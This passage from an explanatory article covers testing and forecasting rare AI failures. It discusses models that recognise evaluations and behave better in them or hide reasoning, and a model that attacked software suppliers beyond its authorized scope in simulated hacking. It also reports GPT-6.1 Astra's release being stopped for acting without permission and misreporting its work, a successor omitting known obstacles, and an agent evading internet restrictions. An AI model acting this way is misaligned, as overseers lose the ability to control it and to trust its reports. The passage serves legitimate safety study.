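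| Direct training plus correction | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecast training plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank by a factor of about eight, and a 14-fold reduction means a factor of about four. In the gridworld, the new method had no advantage until the researchers also corrected the forecast. Before that, training the agent only to earn more reward made its worst cases about as predictable as the new method did.

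Ordinary performance did not suffer in the main experiments. Forecast training raised the gridworld agent's mean return by 27%, compared with 18% for direct training, and cut its worst shortfall from the best possible return by more than two-thirds. In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. On ordinary prompts, forecast training changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its written reasoning over 100 times less than direct training did. For the first token of the actual reply, however, it changed them only about half as much as direct training did.

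In the first attempts on real toxic prompts, both kinds of training ruined the models' replies when the penalty meant to preserve normal behavior acted at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the reply. A gentler version of the method kept the model's replies normal but reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

A model could also have learned to delay its leaks, because the training checked only the first token of each reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 contained the password, 170 of them only after the first token. After training, none contained it, which is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about one in 2,700.

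The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their main experiments used artificial dangers they had planted. The method also needs many scored queries during training, so it suits a developer who expects to make many forecasts from small tests more than one who needs a single estimate before release. It can make a rare danger predictable only if that kind of danger, or something close to it, appears in training.

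### Models that recognize tests

Both methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Current models often show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to the trade news site Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length.

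Recognizing a test does not necessarily change a model's behavior. When behavior does change, the test record becomes misleading, and more tests of the same kind can't fix it. Suppose a model fails in one ordinary task out of 1,000, recognizes 99% of tests and never fails in a test it recognizes. Its failure rate in tests is then one in 100,000, and there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests. If the model recognized only 41% of tests, the measured failure rate would still be 59% of the true one. The elicitation probabilities would also be too low, because the developer measures them in the same tests.

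If some models recognize tests and behave better in them, a developer who compares candidates by their test failures would tend to pick those models, and repeating the comparison would favor them again.

The bias can go the other way when a model treats a simulation as harmless. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking tasks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model attacked software suppliers without authorization in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behavior. In some cases, the model reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway because it considered it harmless.

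The same two models ranked in the opposite order in one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The institute's result shows that even a long clean record would not rule out much higher failure rates in different situations. OpenAI also cautions in its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

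Developers look for evaluation awareness partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* found only three tests for which OpenAI had compared how often GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor reasoned about being graded or monitored. The predecessor did so more often in two of them. GPT-6 Astra might think about grading less, or it might only write less of this down. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

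Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is more convincing than one from a small staged test, but a kind of failure that never appeared in the 54,000 tasks could still happen once in 18,000 tasks.

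Developers can also keep measuring after release, when the queries are real. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehavior whenever outside users let it operate tools. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use and updating the forecast as queries arrive. This mostly avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests, but any warning comes after the model is already in public use.

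### A failed safety test that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within scope and authorization and in accurately telling users what work it had done.

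The new model was better than its predecessor in other ways. It was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

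If OpenAI had averaged the scores, better performance on difficult tasks could have made up for worse behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model finishes 96% of tasks, up from 90%, but stays within its limits in 91%, down from 95%. Its average score rises from 92.5 to 93.5, so someone selecting by the average would release it. Requiring at least 94% on staying within limits would prevent the release, however many tasks the model finished. Tetteh and Fleming set this kind of pass mark by requiring a robot's worst episodes to stay within a cost budget.

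OpenAI's decision had the effect of such a veto because the improvements did not outweigh the safety problems. No public evidence shows that a single test or fixed numerical limit decided it, and Jain's remark about a trade-off suggests that people used judgment. The decision also came during a wider pause, in which OpenAI halted training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions on September 20. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI said that the model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

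OpenAI has used a stricter veto inside the company. After the summer's security incidents, it made alignment tests a condition for using Astra models internally. It first restricted their use, then made them more widely available to its staff as programming agents.

Like CVaR, a veto can't act on failures that the tests missed. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were common enough to appear in internal testing, so the decision doesn't show that a veto can prevent one-in-a-million disasters. To guard against those, a developer could apply the veto to a forecast instead of an observed failure rate. In the worked example, the forecast for the riskiest of a million queries is one in 15, so a limit of one in 100 would block the model, even though a test of 1,000 answers would almost certainly have found no failures.

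On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

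Accurate reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so OpenAI's standard evidently allowed some decline there from GPT-6 Astra. These results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would have compared with GPT-6.1 Astra on the tests that stopped the earlier release. The greater evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether similar scores mean similar behavior in use.

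A veto also weakens when a developer can keep submitting new versions, because each version gets another chance to pass by luck, as the robot policies that took the short route did. Testing each version on new cases does not remove this risk.
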